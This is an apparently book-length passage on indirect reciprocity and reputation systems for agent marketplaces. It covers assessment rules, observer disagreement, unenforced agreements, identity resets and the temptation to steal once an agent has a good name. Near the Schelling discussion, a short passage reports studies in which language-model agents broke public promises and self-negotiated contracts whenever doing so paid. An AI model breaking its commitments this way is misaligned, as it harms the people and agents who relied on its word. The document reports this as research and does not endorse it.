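The other remedy is to consider whom the donor refused. Under the standing rule, a refusal hurts the donor's reputation only if the recipient was in good standing, so B can refuse C without harming its own reputation. *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, 2021) traces this rule to Robert Sugden's 1986 work.

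Observers can also consider the donor's own reputation. The donor and recipient can each be good or bad, and the donor can help or refuse, which makes eight situations to judge and 256 possible assessment rules. Each assessment rule can be paired with any of 16 action rules. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched these combinations in 2004 and 2006 and identified eight now known as the "leading eight". According to *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, each one approaches full cooperation as errors become rare, and a player who deviates from it while everyone else follows it does strictly worse.

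One of the eight is Consistent Standing:

| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | New reputation if donor helps | New reputation if donor refuses | Prescribed action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Good | Good | Bad | Help |
| Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Refuse |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad | Help |
| Bad | Bad | Good | Bad | Help |

In every row, only the prescribed action leads to a good reputation. B is good and C is bad, so B keeps its good reputation by refusing to help C and would lose it by helping. A then helps B. If a software fault stops B from delivering, B's reputation turns bad, but B can recover by helping its next partner, whoever that is.

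All eight rules assign the same reputation in five of the eight possible cases. Helping a good recipient earns a good reputation and refusing one earns a bad reputation, whatever the donor's own reputation was. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The rules differ only in the reputation they assign to a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient. Each of these three cases can be judged good or bad, which gives eight rules.

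These rules need more data than image scoring. To judge a refusal, an observer must know the recipient's reputation at the time, which depends on how the recipient treated others earlier. A registry that stores only an average star rating for each seller does not keep this information.

### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone has the same opinion of any given player. One observer watches each meeting and announces a verdict to everyone, so players agree even when the verdict is wrong. If players keep their own records instead, a single mistake can spread.

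Suppose everyone follows Consistent Standing and starts with a good reputation, but agent 1 mistakes an honest delivery by agent 2 for cheating and marks agent 2 as bad. When agent 2 next asks agent 1 for help, agent 1 refuses and considers this justified. Everyone else sees a good agent refusing another good agent, and marks agent 1 as bad. Agent 3 then refuses to help agent 1, and the others approve. But agent 1 still considers itself good, so it marks agent 3 as bad. One wrong observation has led agent 1 to disagree with the others about three reputations, including its own.

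*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018; included in full in Schmid's thesis) tested how well the leading eight survive such mistakes. Every player kept a private list of who was good and who was bad. Players other than the donor and recipient each saw a given meeting with probability 0.9, and anyone who learned of the action misread it with probability 0.05.

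The first test fixed the strategies of 90 players, with 30 following one of the eight rules, 30 always helping and 30 always refusing. The second let 50 players imitate those who earned more, with b = 5 and c = 1, and measured how often each strategy prevailed. The table lists the three judgments on which the rules differ, followed by the results:

| Rule | Good helps bad | Bad helps bad | Bad refuses bad | Followers rated good by each other | Defectors rated good by followers | Share of time the rule prevails |
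| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| L2, Consistent Standing | Bad | Good | Bad | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| L3, Simple Standing | Good | Good | Good | 90% | 31% | 0.5% |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | 87% | 31% | 0.1% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | 65% | 42% | 0.5% |
| L6, Stern Judging | Bad | Bad | Good | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| L7, Staying | Good | Bad | Bad | 86% | 5% | 24% |
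| L8, Judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Four rules, L3 to L6, almost never prevailed. All four give a bad agent a good reputation for refusing another bad agent, so defectors can improve their reputations by refusing each other, and this gets easier as their number grows. Stern Judging, one of the most successful rules when everyone shares the same opinions, rated friends and defectors at random.

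L8's 50% is misleading because its followers end up considering everyone bad and never help, so they act just like defectors. Followers of L1 and L7 identify defectors well, but they rate unconditional helpers even more highly than each other. This lets unconditional helpers spread, and defectors then exploit them. Defectors prevailed about two-thirds of the time against L1 and L7.

Consistent Standing did best, but its followers rated only 57% of each other as good. They condemn anyone who helps an agent they consider bad. This is part of how the strategy keeps unconditional helpers out, but it also leads followers to condemn each other when their opinions differ. Cooperation rarely exceeded 65% even where Consistent Standing prevailed. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* found it crucial under private judgment that good donors keep their reputation when they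 help a bad recipient. Only half of the leading eight allow this.

Schmid also calculates the effects of one wrong opinion if nobody makes another mistake. Under four of the rules, the population usually recovers quickly and without further refusals. Under Stern Judging and Judging, the mistake causes one more refusal on average. These two rules and two others can also leave the population permanently split into two camps that consider each other bad.

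These results assume that players rarely try new strategies. When 1% to 10% of strategy changes were random experiments, L1 and L7 coexisted with unconditional helpers, and cooperation was higher. Agent markets may be closer to that case because owners can try a new strategy whenever they like.

### Restoring agreement

The obvious solution is to have everyone use the same judgments. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) modelled a small group of observers who pool their opinions and broadcast one verdict on each player. With b = 5, c = 1 and error rates of 2%, Stern Judging sustained cooperation when players relied on the broadcast but not when they judged privately. Two observers were usually enough. When players could choose between the public verdict and their own judgment, use of the public verdict spread because it led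 to more cooperation and higher payoffs.

The best way to combine the observers' opinions depended on the assessment rule. Strict institutions, such as one that calls a player good only if all observers agree, worked best for Stern Judging and Simple Standing. Image scoring did better with tolerant institutions, such as one that requires only a single observer to think the player is good. Tolerance protects honest players who have occasionally refused a cheat, which fixes much of the flaw in the three-player example. Even image scoring can therefore work if the registry is lenient about isolated refusals.

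A shared verdict stops disagreements from spreading even when it is wrong. If the registry wrongly lists agent 2 as bad, everyone refuses agent 2 and everyone agrees that the refusals are justified. Under Consistent Standing, agent 2 recovers by helping its next partner, but until then it loses every potential partner, whereas a private mistake would have lost it only one. A shared judge is also a much more attractive target for bribery or hacking, which the model does not cover because its observers make only random mistakes.

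Gossip can have the same effect without a central judge. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) shows that a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues ranges from private judgment without gossip to fully shared judgment with unlimited gossip. Cooperation needs a critical amount of gossip between these extremes. Software agents can exchange opinions with very little effort, so they may easily reach that amount if the opinions are honest.

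Schmid tested two ways of coping with private judgments. In the first, random forgiveness, observers sometimes gave a good reputation where their rule called for a bad one. This made things worse because each exception created another disagreement. Graded scores worked much better. Observers added or subtracted points and considered a player good if its total reached a threshold, so a single misread action rarely changed the verdict. Four of the leading eight then sustained high cooperation despite considerable noise. Averaging many reviews offers similar protection but still leaves out whether a refusal was justified.

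Another result in the thesis casts doubt on whether assessment rules need to be this complicated. Under a strategy that Schmid calls Generous Scoring, players look only at what a partner did last. They trust anyone who helped and forgive a refusal with a certain probability. If everyone plays this way, no other strategy can do better, however sophisticated. Others may do equally well, though, and so could still spread by chance.

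### Jobs with more than two agents

Agents often work in groups, where refusing to help a cheat also means refusing to help its honest colleagues. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, using a public goods game. Each of three players can put 1 into a pool, which is multiplied by R and divided equally among them. With R = 2, each player gains 1 if all contribute. If only two contribute, they gain 0.33 each and the third player gains 1.33.

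A reputation rule for this game must cover groups in which neither, one or both of the other two players are bad. Wei and colleagues checked all 262,144 combinations of assessment and action rules, assuming that everyone agrees on each player's reputation. Intended contributions failed 2% of the time, and observers wrongly assigned good and bad reputations at rates of 2% each. At R = 2, 656 combinations sustained some cooperation and resisted every alternative strategy. Of these, 128 achieved more than 91% of the possible gain. Only those 128 still met both conditions at R = 1.1, where players gain little even if everyone contributes.

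These 128 combinations share a principle that Wei and colleagues call "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players should contribute if all the others are good, and observers condemn those who don't. If exactly one of the others is bad, a good player should hold back, and doing so doesn't harm its reputation. Good players need to stop at one bad member rather than wait for a majority because a defector who enters a cooperative population nearly always finds itself among good players, and it would profit from every job if they kept contributing. Groups with two bad members are so rare in such a population that it hardly matters how the rule treats them. In groups of four, 2,048 combinations followed the same principle.

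The abstract describes the principle as necessary and sufficient for cooperation to emerge, but the results support a weaker claim. The principle is necessary only when contributing brings little benefit, because at R = 2 another 528 combinations also sustained some cooperation. It isn't always sufficient either, because in 12 of the 128 combinations the population settles into cooperation only if enough players start with good reputations. Otherwise, almost everyone ends up with a bad reputation and keeps it.

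The 12 rules make it hard for bad players to regain a good reputation. Some allow this only in groups with at least one good member, and the strictest require both other members to be good. Such groups hardly ever form when good players are rare. In two-player games, the population returns to the same level of good reputations whatever level it starts from.

Tipping points also require lopsided errors. In the case Wei and colleagues examined most closely, tipping points appeared only when observers wrongly gave bad reputations more than about 20 times as often as they wrongly gave good ones. A marketplace that accepts unfounded complaints and almost never restores a lost reputation would be at risk. The remedies are to give agents a realistic way to regain a good reputation and to check accusations before publishing them.

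The rule of halting whenever one member has a bad reputation also stops more jobs by mistake in larger groups. If 2% of agents wrongly have a bad reputation, the rule would mistakenly stop about 6% of jobs done by random groups of three and 18% of those done by groups of ten. A real market could replace the suspect member instead, but the model leaves out that option.

### Language models as judges

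Markets may use language models to decide who deserves a good reputation, so Wei and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in late 2025. They showed each model the three-player game, the players' reputations and one player's action, and asked it to approve or disapprove of the action. They repeated each situation 50 times. In the main test, they labeled the actions "X" and "Y" so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not influence the answers.

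With only this information, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back in almost every situation. That is close to image scoring and has the same flaw, because the models condemned good players for holding back against cheats. Wei and colleagues then gave the models either a summary of what the leading eight have in common or the goal of sustaining cooperation and deterring free-riders. With either one, the models were more willing to approve of holding back when the other two players were bad. When exactly one was bad, they still approved only in a minority of cases.

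Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving to protect cooperation in the long run. But the test measured what the models consider acceptable by default, not whether they can apply a rule. None of the prompts contained the three-player principle, and the models were told to treat the summary of the leading eight as non-binding inspiration. A marketplace could state its rule explicitly or put it into ordinary code, and use the model only to decide whether the work was done.

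Forgiving agents can do similar damage when they act as trading partners. *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) modelled populations in which people adapt their behaviour and AI agents follow a fixed strategy. Agents that helped everyone encouraged people to defect, while agents that helped only those with good reputations increased cooperation. When people judged each other privately, the selective agents also made it easier to tell defectors from honest people. An assistant trained to help everyone may therefore weaken people's incentive to be honest with it.

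### What the mechanism takes for granted

The models in this section assume that each player keeps the same identity. If a cheat can take a new identity before every job, nobody ever recognises it, so q, the probability that a partner knows its reputation, is zero, and cheating is the better strategy however large the benefit b is. The problem is worse because discriminators help partners they know nothing about, and Nowak and Sigmund found that more trusting discriminators always outcompete less trusting ones.

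These models also assume that the record is mostly truthful and that mistakes are random. A seller who buys fake feedback creates errors that all favour it. Even honest reviewers can only report what they notice. A buyer who finds out a month later that the 10,000 customer records are still dirty may already have left a good review.

Future profit must also be worth more than the gain from cheating today. The models keep b and c the same in every meeting, but a seller in a real market can build a record on five-cent sales and then cheat on a much larger order. If it earns three cents on each small sale, gaining $1 by cheating once is worth more than the profit on 33 of them. A seller whose owner plans to shut it down next week has even less future profit to lose.

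## Agreements backed only by reputation

Paid commitment needs someone who can collect compensation, and most of the better reputation rules need observers who agree about who deserves help. Krellner and Han combine the two mechanisms and remove both requirements. Their players pay to make a public agreement that nobody enforces, and observers judge only how players act within that agreement.

### How a round works

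Two players, drawn at random from a population of 100, play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both can help each other. Cooperating costs c = 1 and gives the partner b. Each round has three steps:

1. Each player decides whether to offer an agreement to cooperate. If both offer, the agreement becomes public and each pays the arrangement cost ε. If either holds back, there is no agreement and nobody pays.
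2. Each player cooperates or defects.
3. Everyone else observes. Under an agreement, cooperating earns a good reputation and defecting a bad one. Without an agreement, observers ignore what both players did.

Three rules for signing and three for cooperating make nine strategies:

| | Never cooperates | Cooperates only under an agreement | Always cooperates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Never signs** | Defector | Acts like a defector | Plain cooperator |
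| **Signs if the partner is good** | Careful fake committer | Careful upholder | Careful cooperator |
| **Signs with anyone** | Trusting fake committer | Trusting upholder | Trusting cooperator |

On average, a player with strategy i earns the following from a player with strategy j:

P_ij = −ε·w_ij·w_ji − c·x_ij + b·x_ji

Here w_ij is the probability that i is willing to sign with j. It is 1 for trusting players, 0 for those who never sign, and r_j for careful players, where r_j is the share of the population that considers j good. The probability that i cooperates with j is x_ij. For upholders, x_ij is w_ij·w_ji, the probability that the two have an agreement. For all other players, it is either 1 or 0.

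Each new agreement overwrites the last verdict, so a reputation depends only on what a player did in its latest agreement and on how many observers misread it. If 1% misread it, upholders have a reputation of 0.99 and fake committers 0.01. With b = 5.5 and ε = 1, the formula then gives these earnings for the row player:

| | Careful upholder | Trusting upholder | Careful fake committer | Defector |
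| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Careful upholder** | 3.43 | 3.47 | −0.02 | 0 |
| **Trusting upholder** | 3.47 | 3.50 | −1.98 | 0 |
| **Careful fake committer** | 0.04 | 4.46 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defector** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among careful upholders, a player who breaks one agreement saves 1, but its reputation falls to 0.01. It then finds a willing partner in only about one meeting in a hundred. Until it finds one, it misses a deal worth about 3.4 at every meeting, or roughly 340 in total.

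### Why observers don't have to agree

When observers judge privately, some may wrongly think that C, a known cheat, is good. Honest agent B from the earlier example can then lose its good reputation for refusing to cooperate with C, even though B can't control what those observers think.

B controls whether it signs an agreement. If it declines, observers have nothing to judge, whatever they think of C. Opinions about B can still differ because some observers misread B's actions, but those mistakes no longer spread to the next judgment. Krellner and Han compare their rule to L7, one of the leading eight, which ignores how a player treats a bad partner. Their rule replaces each observer's private opinion of the partner with the public fact of whether the players have an agreement.

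Agreements backed only by reputation work only if both sides have to sign. If observers judged anyone who offered to cooperate, a partner could escape judgment by never offering, and nobody would have a reason to make the first offer. If they judged anyone who turned an offer down, a cheat could make offers to honest players and damage the reputation of those who refused.

Both sides also need something to contribute to the same deal, but in the one-sided donation game the recipient has no promise to keep. Krellner and Han suggest that their results would still apply to a pact in which two players promise to help whichever of them needs it first, as in a defensive alliance between states.

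### When cooperation evolves

Krellner and Han started their main simulations with 100 defectors, which they considered the hardest setting. Other starting populations they tried, such as a random mix of strategies, led to the same long-term behaviour. In each of 100,000 turns, a random player switched to a random strategy with probability 0.01. Otherwise, one player considered imitating another under the imitation rule used earlier, with w = 1. Krellner and Han averaged 100 runs for each combination of b and ε.

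In the standard setting, where observers misread 1% of actions, players cooperated more than 70% of the time almost everywhere that b − 1 exceeded ε, which is also the condition for a kept agreement to be profitable. The limit is the same for enforced agreements whose cost the two sides share, because in both cases free-riders can't make someone else pay their share. In the data-cleaning example, where b = 4, each side could pay up to 3.

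With b = 1.5 and ε = 1, two upholders would each lose 0.5 by signing, and cooperation died out. Defectors and careful fake committers took over. These fake committers rarely sign in such a population because they don't trust each other either.

With b = 5.5 and ε = 1, careful upholders became by far the most common type. They get started easily because a lone upholder among defectors loses nothing when the defectors refuse to sign. The fixation formula from the first section gives such a newcomer about a 13% chance of taking over, 13 times its chance by luck alone. The paper's supplement gives 97%, which can't be right. The newcomer earns exactly what the defectors earn, so it is as likely to disappear as to gain its first imitator, and its chance of taking over can't exceed one half. The main simulations don't use the supplement's figures.

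### Trust, fakery and recovery

Careful upholders occasionally distrust an honest partner because of a misread action and miss a good deal. Trusting upholders don't make this mistake. At b = 5.5, they earn about 0.035 more per meeting as long as everyone is honest, and a single trusting upholder has a 3.5% chance of replacing a whole population of careful upholders.

Faking becomes more profitable as trust spreads. In a population of only trusting and careful upholders, a careful fake committer earns more than either once trusting upholders make up more than about 78%. If trusting upholders make up the whole population, a single careful fake committer has about a 64% chance of replacing them. Careful upholders can then invade again, since fake committers earn nothing from each other. In the simulations, the cycle often stopped before fake committers took over, because enough careful upholders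 remained to hold them back.

The same process explains the odd result that cooperation fell when benefits became very large compared with the arrangement cost. Each honest deal that a careful upholder misses is then worth more, so trusting everyone becomes more attractive. Being careful is the better policy once about 1.8% of partners are fake committers at b = 5.5, but the threshold rises to about 3.7% at b = 9.5. At the higher benefit, fake committers also need a larger majority of trusting upholders, about 89%, but the population drifts towards trust twice as fast. In the simulations, trusting players and fake committers were both more common at b = 9.5, and careful upholders were less common.

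More frequent misreading had a similar effect. Without errors, cooperation came close to 90% wherever agreements were worth their cost. A 5% error rate reduced it considerably when benefits were high, because careful upholders missed more honest deals.

### Two assumptions

The results depend on everyone knowing, without error, whether two players had an agreement. Observers who get this wrong will mistake a breach for a harmless refusal, or a harmless refusal for a breach. Krellner and Han expect both mistakes to reduce cooperation but did not test this. A public register of signed agreements would meet the requirement, but contracts exchanged privately between two agents would not.

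They also let every player see every action, which no market does. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a partner knows about a fake committer's last breach with probability q and otherwise signs. The fake committer then earns (1 − q)(b − ε) per meeting among upholders, who earn b − c − ε from each other. Honesty earns more only if

q > c/(b − ε)

This is the image-scoring condition with the arrangement cost ε subtracted from the benefit b. At b = 5.5 and ε = 1, partners must know about a breach at least 22% of the time. A higher arrangement cost raises that minimum, because an agent loses less when it is shut out of agreements.

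The other assumption is that players with a bad reputation can sometimes restore it. They can do so only by keeping an agreement, which requires someone to sign one with them. Trusting players are willing to sign with players whom others distrust. Without any trusting players, a player whom nobody considers good is permanently shut out of agreements.

At first this helps honest players. With 50 observers who each misread 5% of actions, there is an 8% chance at each breach that all of them see it correctly and the fake committer is permanently shut out. An honest player would be shut out only if all 50 misread the same action, which practically never happens. With three observers, though, it happens about once in 8,000 agreements. Given enough time, even players who carefully uphold their agreements would all lose their reputations, and they would stop cooperating because none of them would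 make an agreement with another.

Krellner and Han repeated their simulations under three versions of this problem, in which nobody is shut out, only fake committers are, or everyone who signs agreements eventually is. Cooperation evolved in all three. Random changes of strategy probably help here, because they keep introducing trusting players who let those who were shut out back in. A market where every newcomer starts out distrusted has the same problem from the first day, and needs someone willing to take the first risk.

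These numbers understate the danger to honest agents in a real market, because the model treats each observer's mistakes as independent. A single false complaint can ruin an honest seller's reputation with everyone who reads it. Krellner and Han mention a possible remedy: giving agents credit for cooperating even without an agreement. A distrusted seller could then recover by doing a job that nobody had promised to reciprocate. They have not tested this, and observers would again have to judge behavior outside agreements.

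### Who enforces a promise

The idea that future dealings can enforce a promise is much older than this model. Schelling (1980) set it out in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He argued that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy trust, and with it later agreements that each side expects to be worth more than cheating now. Schelling also saw that being open to punishment is useful. A company that others can sue can borrow money, while a contractor with no assets, whose conduct nobody else will hear about, may find nobody willing to deal with it.

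When two parties expect no later dealings, Schelling proposed splitting the current deal into a series of smaller ones. The seller could deliver the 10,000 customer records in ten batches, with 40 cents due for each. A seller who cheats on the first batch then gains 40 cents but loses the other nine payments, whereas one paid all at once could cheat and keep the full $4. The seller still has an incentive to cheat on the last batch, because no later payments depend on it.

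*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) shows that a promise about a later game can deter cheating now only if the players will have a reason to keep it. In its example, two players first play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cheating a friendly partner gains 20. If the second game is also a Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to be friendly in it is worthless, because neither player has a reason to keep it. In another version, the second game gives each player 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are hostile, and in either case neither gains by switching alone. The players can then agree to be friendly in the second game if both were friendly in the first, and hostile otherwise. A player who cheats gains 20 in the first game but loses 30 in the second, and the threat is credible because hostility is the best reply to hostility.

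In Myerson's example, the wronged partner punishes the breach. Krellner and Han's players may never meet again, so the punishment has to come from strangers who heard about the breach. These strangers have a good reason to refuse to sign with the cheat, because at b = 5.5 and ε = 1 an upholder loses 2 by signing with a fake committer and nothing by refusing. Under image scoring, by contrast, refusing to help a cheat damages the refuser's own reputation.

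A public promise does little to constrain an agent when no later partner will know that the agent broke it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned public promises to nine language models in one-off games with no penalty for breaking them. The models broke them in 56.6% of cases. Models might be more likely to keep promises they make themselves, but *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language-model agents broke contracts when it suited them, including contracts they had negotiated.

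### What the payment is for

The arrangement cost ε cannot keep players honest as a deposit would, because a player who pays it loses the money whether they then cooperate or defect. *A commitment account of norm externalisation* (Khan, 2025) defines a commitment as a signal sent before play that makes following through more attractive to the sender and leads the receiver to expect it. Paying ε does not meet the first condition. A fake committer who expects to meet an upholder will pay 1 to gain 5.5.

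The payment encourages players to screen their partners. Someone who signs with a fake committer loses ε as well as the cost of cooperating, so a higher ε increases the losses from indiscriminate trust. At b = 5.5, cutting ε from 1 to 0.1 raises the share of fake committers at which carefulness becomes worthwhile from 1.8% to 3.9%. Paying for a public agreement also shows observers which actions to judge. A player who breaks the agreement is punished by losing their good reputation and, with it, later deals.

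An entry in a public register would be an inexpensive way to mark an agreement. Krellner and Han nevertheless wonder whether extravagant weddings serve a purpose, because cooperation in their simulations improved when agreements cost more relative to very large benefits. But their players couldn't choose how much to spend. A couple that books a cheaper venue saves money, and their guests may take the marriage just as seriously, so lavish spending might not last.

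## Identities that can be discarded or copied

In a reputation system, a cheat's punishment is a bad reputation attached to its name. Cheats face the same punishment under the unenforced agreements that Krellner and Han studied. An owner can escape it by dropping that name and registering a new one. This identity reset, also called whitewashing, was already easy on the websites of the 1990s, where opening a new account took a few keystrokes.

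### Why newcomers pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) works out how much cooperation survives when new names are free. In its model, random pairs of players play a Prisoner's Dilemma in each period. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1, defecting against a cooperator earns 2, cooperating with a defector loses 1, and mutual defection earns 0. After each period, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an old player with a new name.

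When names are permanent, a mild rule is enough to deter cheating: cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous period. A player who cheats gains 1 but then loses 2 at the next meeting. When players can change names freely, a cheat comes back as a newcomer and the others cooperate with it again.

Players could instead agree to stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats. Nobody would then cheat on purpose, but a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for everybody. In a large population, someone makes a mistake in almost every period.

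A sturdier rule makes newcomers "pay their dues": they cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them. Players who cheat and then change their names have to go through this again. If players stay for ten periods on average (α = 0.1), it is enough for established players to cheat newcomers in about 58% of periods. When an established player cheats a newcomer, the newcomer gets −1 instead of 1 and the established player gets 2 instead of 1, so their combined payoff falls by 1. The average loss over a lifetime is 1/(2 − α), or about 0.53 out of a possible 10. The loss is proportionally larger in markets with high turnover. If players stay for only four periods on average, they lose 14% of what they could have earned.

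Friedman and Resnick also proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes. Established players must earn enough more than newcomers that no one gains by cheating and starting again. In this game, letting established players exploit newcomers creates that gap with the least waste, because the established players keep part of what the newcomers lose. Starting newcomers on small deals wastes more, since nobody receives the value of the deals that don't happen.

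Where players can pay each other, newcomers can pay dues without any value being lost. Suppose new sellers in the data-cleaning market get $2.50 for their first job instead of $4, and buyers pay in advance. An honest seller earns $1.50 on the first job and $3 on each later one. A seller who sends junk every time and changes its name after each job earns $2.50 per job. Their total earnings are equal after three jobs, and the honest seller is ahead from the fourth. The discount goes to the buyer, so it harms only honest sellers who leave early. But an owner who needs an agent for only one or two jobs still earns more by cheating.

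### Entry fees and once-only names

A market can also charge for each new name. If it shares the fees among existing players, the money isn't wasted, but some players may stay only to collect their share. Players who leave early never get their fee back. If the market keeps the fees, it may exclude people with little money.

Friedman and Resnick illustrate the second problem with rich players who care about a dollar only a hundredth as much as poor ones do. With α = 0.1, a poor player can gain at most 10 from taking part, so won't pay a fee above 10. A fee of 10 is worth only 0.1 to a rich player, who gains 1 from a single act of cheating. Deterring rich players would take a fee of about 111, which no poor player would pay.

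Friedman and Resnick preferred a third solution, the once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A trusted intermediary gives each person at most one such identifier per market, without learning which one it is. They explain the cryptography with an envelope. You write your chosen identifier on a letter, put it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and sign the outside. The intermediary checks that you have never applied before and signs the sealed envelope. The carbon paper copies that signature onto the letter, so your identifier is certified but nobody can trace it to you.

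Players can still use ordinary names, but everyone distrusts those names, so honest players all choose certified ones. Newcomers with certified names then no longer have to accept poor treatment while they build a reputation, because they can't be known cheats who have changed their names.

This shifts the problem to verifying applicants, since a person can borrow other people's identities and a company that owns agents can set up subsidiaries. If one name covers a larger market, such as all online auctions instead of one category, a bad record affects more of its owner's trading, but the owner's activities also become easier to link.

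### When a good reputation becomes tempting

Dues and fees work by making a new identity worth less than an old one. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out in *Tempting the Agent* that an old identity also gives its owner the chance to steal more.

In their model, a reputation has two parts, each between 0 and 1. The level F measures how good the ratings are, and the maturity M measures how much recent evidence supports them. Together they determine the volume v(F, M), the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent. In the simulations, v = √(F × M). At a level of 0.9, an agent with a maturity of 0.04 attracts 19% of the maximum volume, while one with a maturity of 0.81 attracts 85%.

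In each period, the owner either works honestly or steals. Honest work earns a fee f per unit of volume, less the cost of good service and of locking up any stake. Stealing takes a share θ of the volume but forfeits the stake, which is a share κS of the volume. The owner also pays a fixed cost κR to get back into business, and continues with a worse reputation. The temptation function, Δ, is the value of stealing minus the value of staying honest:

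Δ(F, M) = (θ − κS − f)v − κR + aκSv + (cost of good service) + β[V(after stealing) − V(after honest work)]

Here, a is the cost per period of locking up one unit of stake, and V is the most the owner can earn from a given reputation onwards. The discount factor β is the value today of a dollar received in the next period. The cost of good service adds to the temptation to steal because only an honest owner pays it. Stealing is profitable if Δ is positive.

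Suppose an agent handles customers' money and receives $1,000 per period at its best possible reputation. It charges 10% (f = 0.1), and the owner could take 80% (θ = 0.8). Returning to business costs $50, so κR = 0.05 if we count $1,000 as a volume of 1. Locked funds cost 5% per period (a = 0.05).

Consider first an owner who cares only about the current period. Setting the immediate gain from stealing to zero at the maximum volume, v(1,1), gives the smallest stake that removes the temptation:

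κS = [θ − f − κR/v(1,1)] / (1 − a) = (0.8 − 0.1 − 0.05) / 0.95 ≈ 0.68

With a stake of $684, stealing nets $66 ($800 − $684 − $50), the same as honest work (the $100 fee minus $34 for the locked funds).

This threshold ignores future income, which usually favours honesty. Gatta and colleagues derive an exact solution for the limiting case in which reputations barely change from one period to the next. For the same agent, and assuming that a new name attracts $10 per period, it gives these results:

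| Discount factor β | Lifetime fees per $1 of volume | Volume above which stealing pays, with no stake | Stake needed at full volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0.10 | $71 | 68% |
| 0.5 | $0.20 | $82 | 61% |
| 0.8 | $0.50 | $153 | 34% |
| 0.9 | $1.00 | Never | None |

At β = 0.8, each extra dollar of volume adds 50 cents to what the owner would earn honestly over time and 80 cents to what it could steal now, so a better reputation makes stealing more tempting. The small agents stay honest because stealing wouldn't cover the $50 cost of returning, while the most trusted ones steal. At β = 0.9, the extra dollar adds $1 in honest fees, more than the 80 cents the owner could steal, so a better reputation makes stealing less tempting. In general, without a stake, temptation rises with reputation if θ is greater than f/(1 − β).

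A market that waives deposits for established agents may therefore be exempting the agents it should worry about. The market can also reduce θ with instalments like those Schelling proposed. If customers pay in ten parts and stop after a theft, the owner can take only about 8% of the volume at once. That is less than the 10% fee, so stealing doesn't pay even for an owner who plans to quit.

The last row of the table is too optimistic for most markets because it covers the limiting case in which a thief never rebuilds its reputation. Suppose instead that an owner with β = 0.9 can return to full volume after 12 periods without income. Stealing every 13th period, for a net $750 each time, is then worth about $1,006 today, compared with $1,000 for permanent honesty. How quickly an owner can build trust under a new name matters as much as how much the owner values the future.

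Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, with θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06. They measured the share of rating and maturity combinations at which stealing is the better choice. Larger stakes and more patient owners generally reduced that share. The exact solution matched the simulations closely when reputations moved 0.1% of the way towards their new value each period. As that rate rose to 20%, the match got worse, and temptation no longer moved in one direction as reputation improved. The parameters don't come from market data, so the results can't be used to estimate how many real agents would steal.

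### Keeping a damaged name or starting again

After a theft, an owner can keep the damaged name or start again under a new one. Gatta and colleagues found that forcing a restart deters theft more than keeping the damaged name does, even though easy restarts weaken reputation.

If an agent has a rating of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.81, and each period's feedback makes up a tenth of the rating, a theft that earns the worst possible feedback lowers the rating to 0.81. The maturity doesn't fall, because the record is as long as before. The agent's volume drops only from 85% of the maximum to 81%, whereas under a new name it would drop to 1%.

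An owner who can choose will keep a damaged name for as long as it attracts more business than a new one. Expelling an owner who steals removes that option. But if new names are free, the thief can return under one, so no market can leave a thief worse off than a newcomer. A market should therefore record proven theft against the name and close the account, instead of averaging one terrible review with many good ones.

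The formal result compares the two cases with the value of future business held fixed. That value adjusts in the simulations, but stealing was still generally profitable at fewer reputations when a restart was forced.

### Names that can be sold

An owner can avoid building a reputation from scratch by buying a name that already has one. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name. In the model, if customers can't see that a name has been sold, there is always a market for names, and good firms are never the only buyers of good names.

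The reason, Hakenes and Peitz explain in *Observable Reputation Trading* (2006), is that a good owner can build a reputation alone, while a bad owner can't. A bad owner may therefore be willing to pay more for an established name. In the example above, with β = 0.9, an honest buyer could earn fees worth $1,000 today from a fully established name. But if that buyer could build an equally good record in ten periods, buying the name would gain it only the fees it would otherwise miss during those periods, worth at most about $650 today. A thief who could never build such a record would gain $800 from using the name once.

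Banning sales also has a drawback, because an owner who is about to leave has little reason to stay honest unless they can sell the name. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2002) found that a market for names gives old owners as much incentive to work hard as young owners, but that more able owners still couldn't outbid less able ones for good names. *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (2008) found that trade in names can lower what good firms earn from their reputations before they retire.

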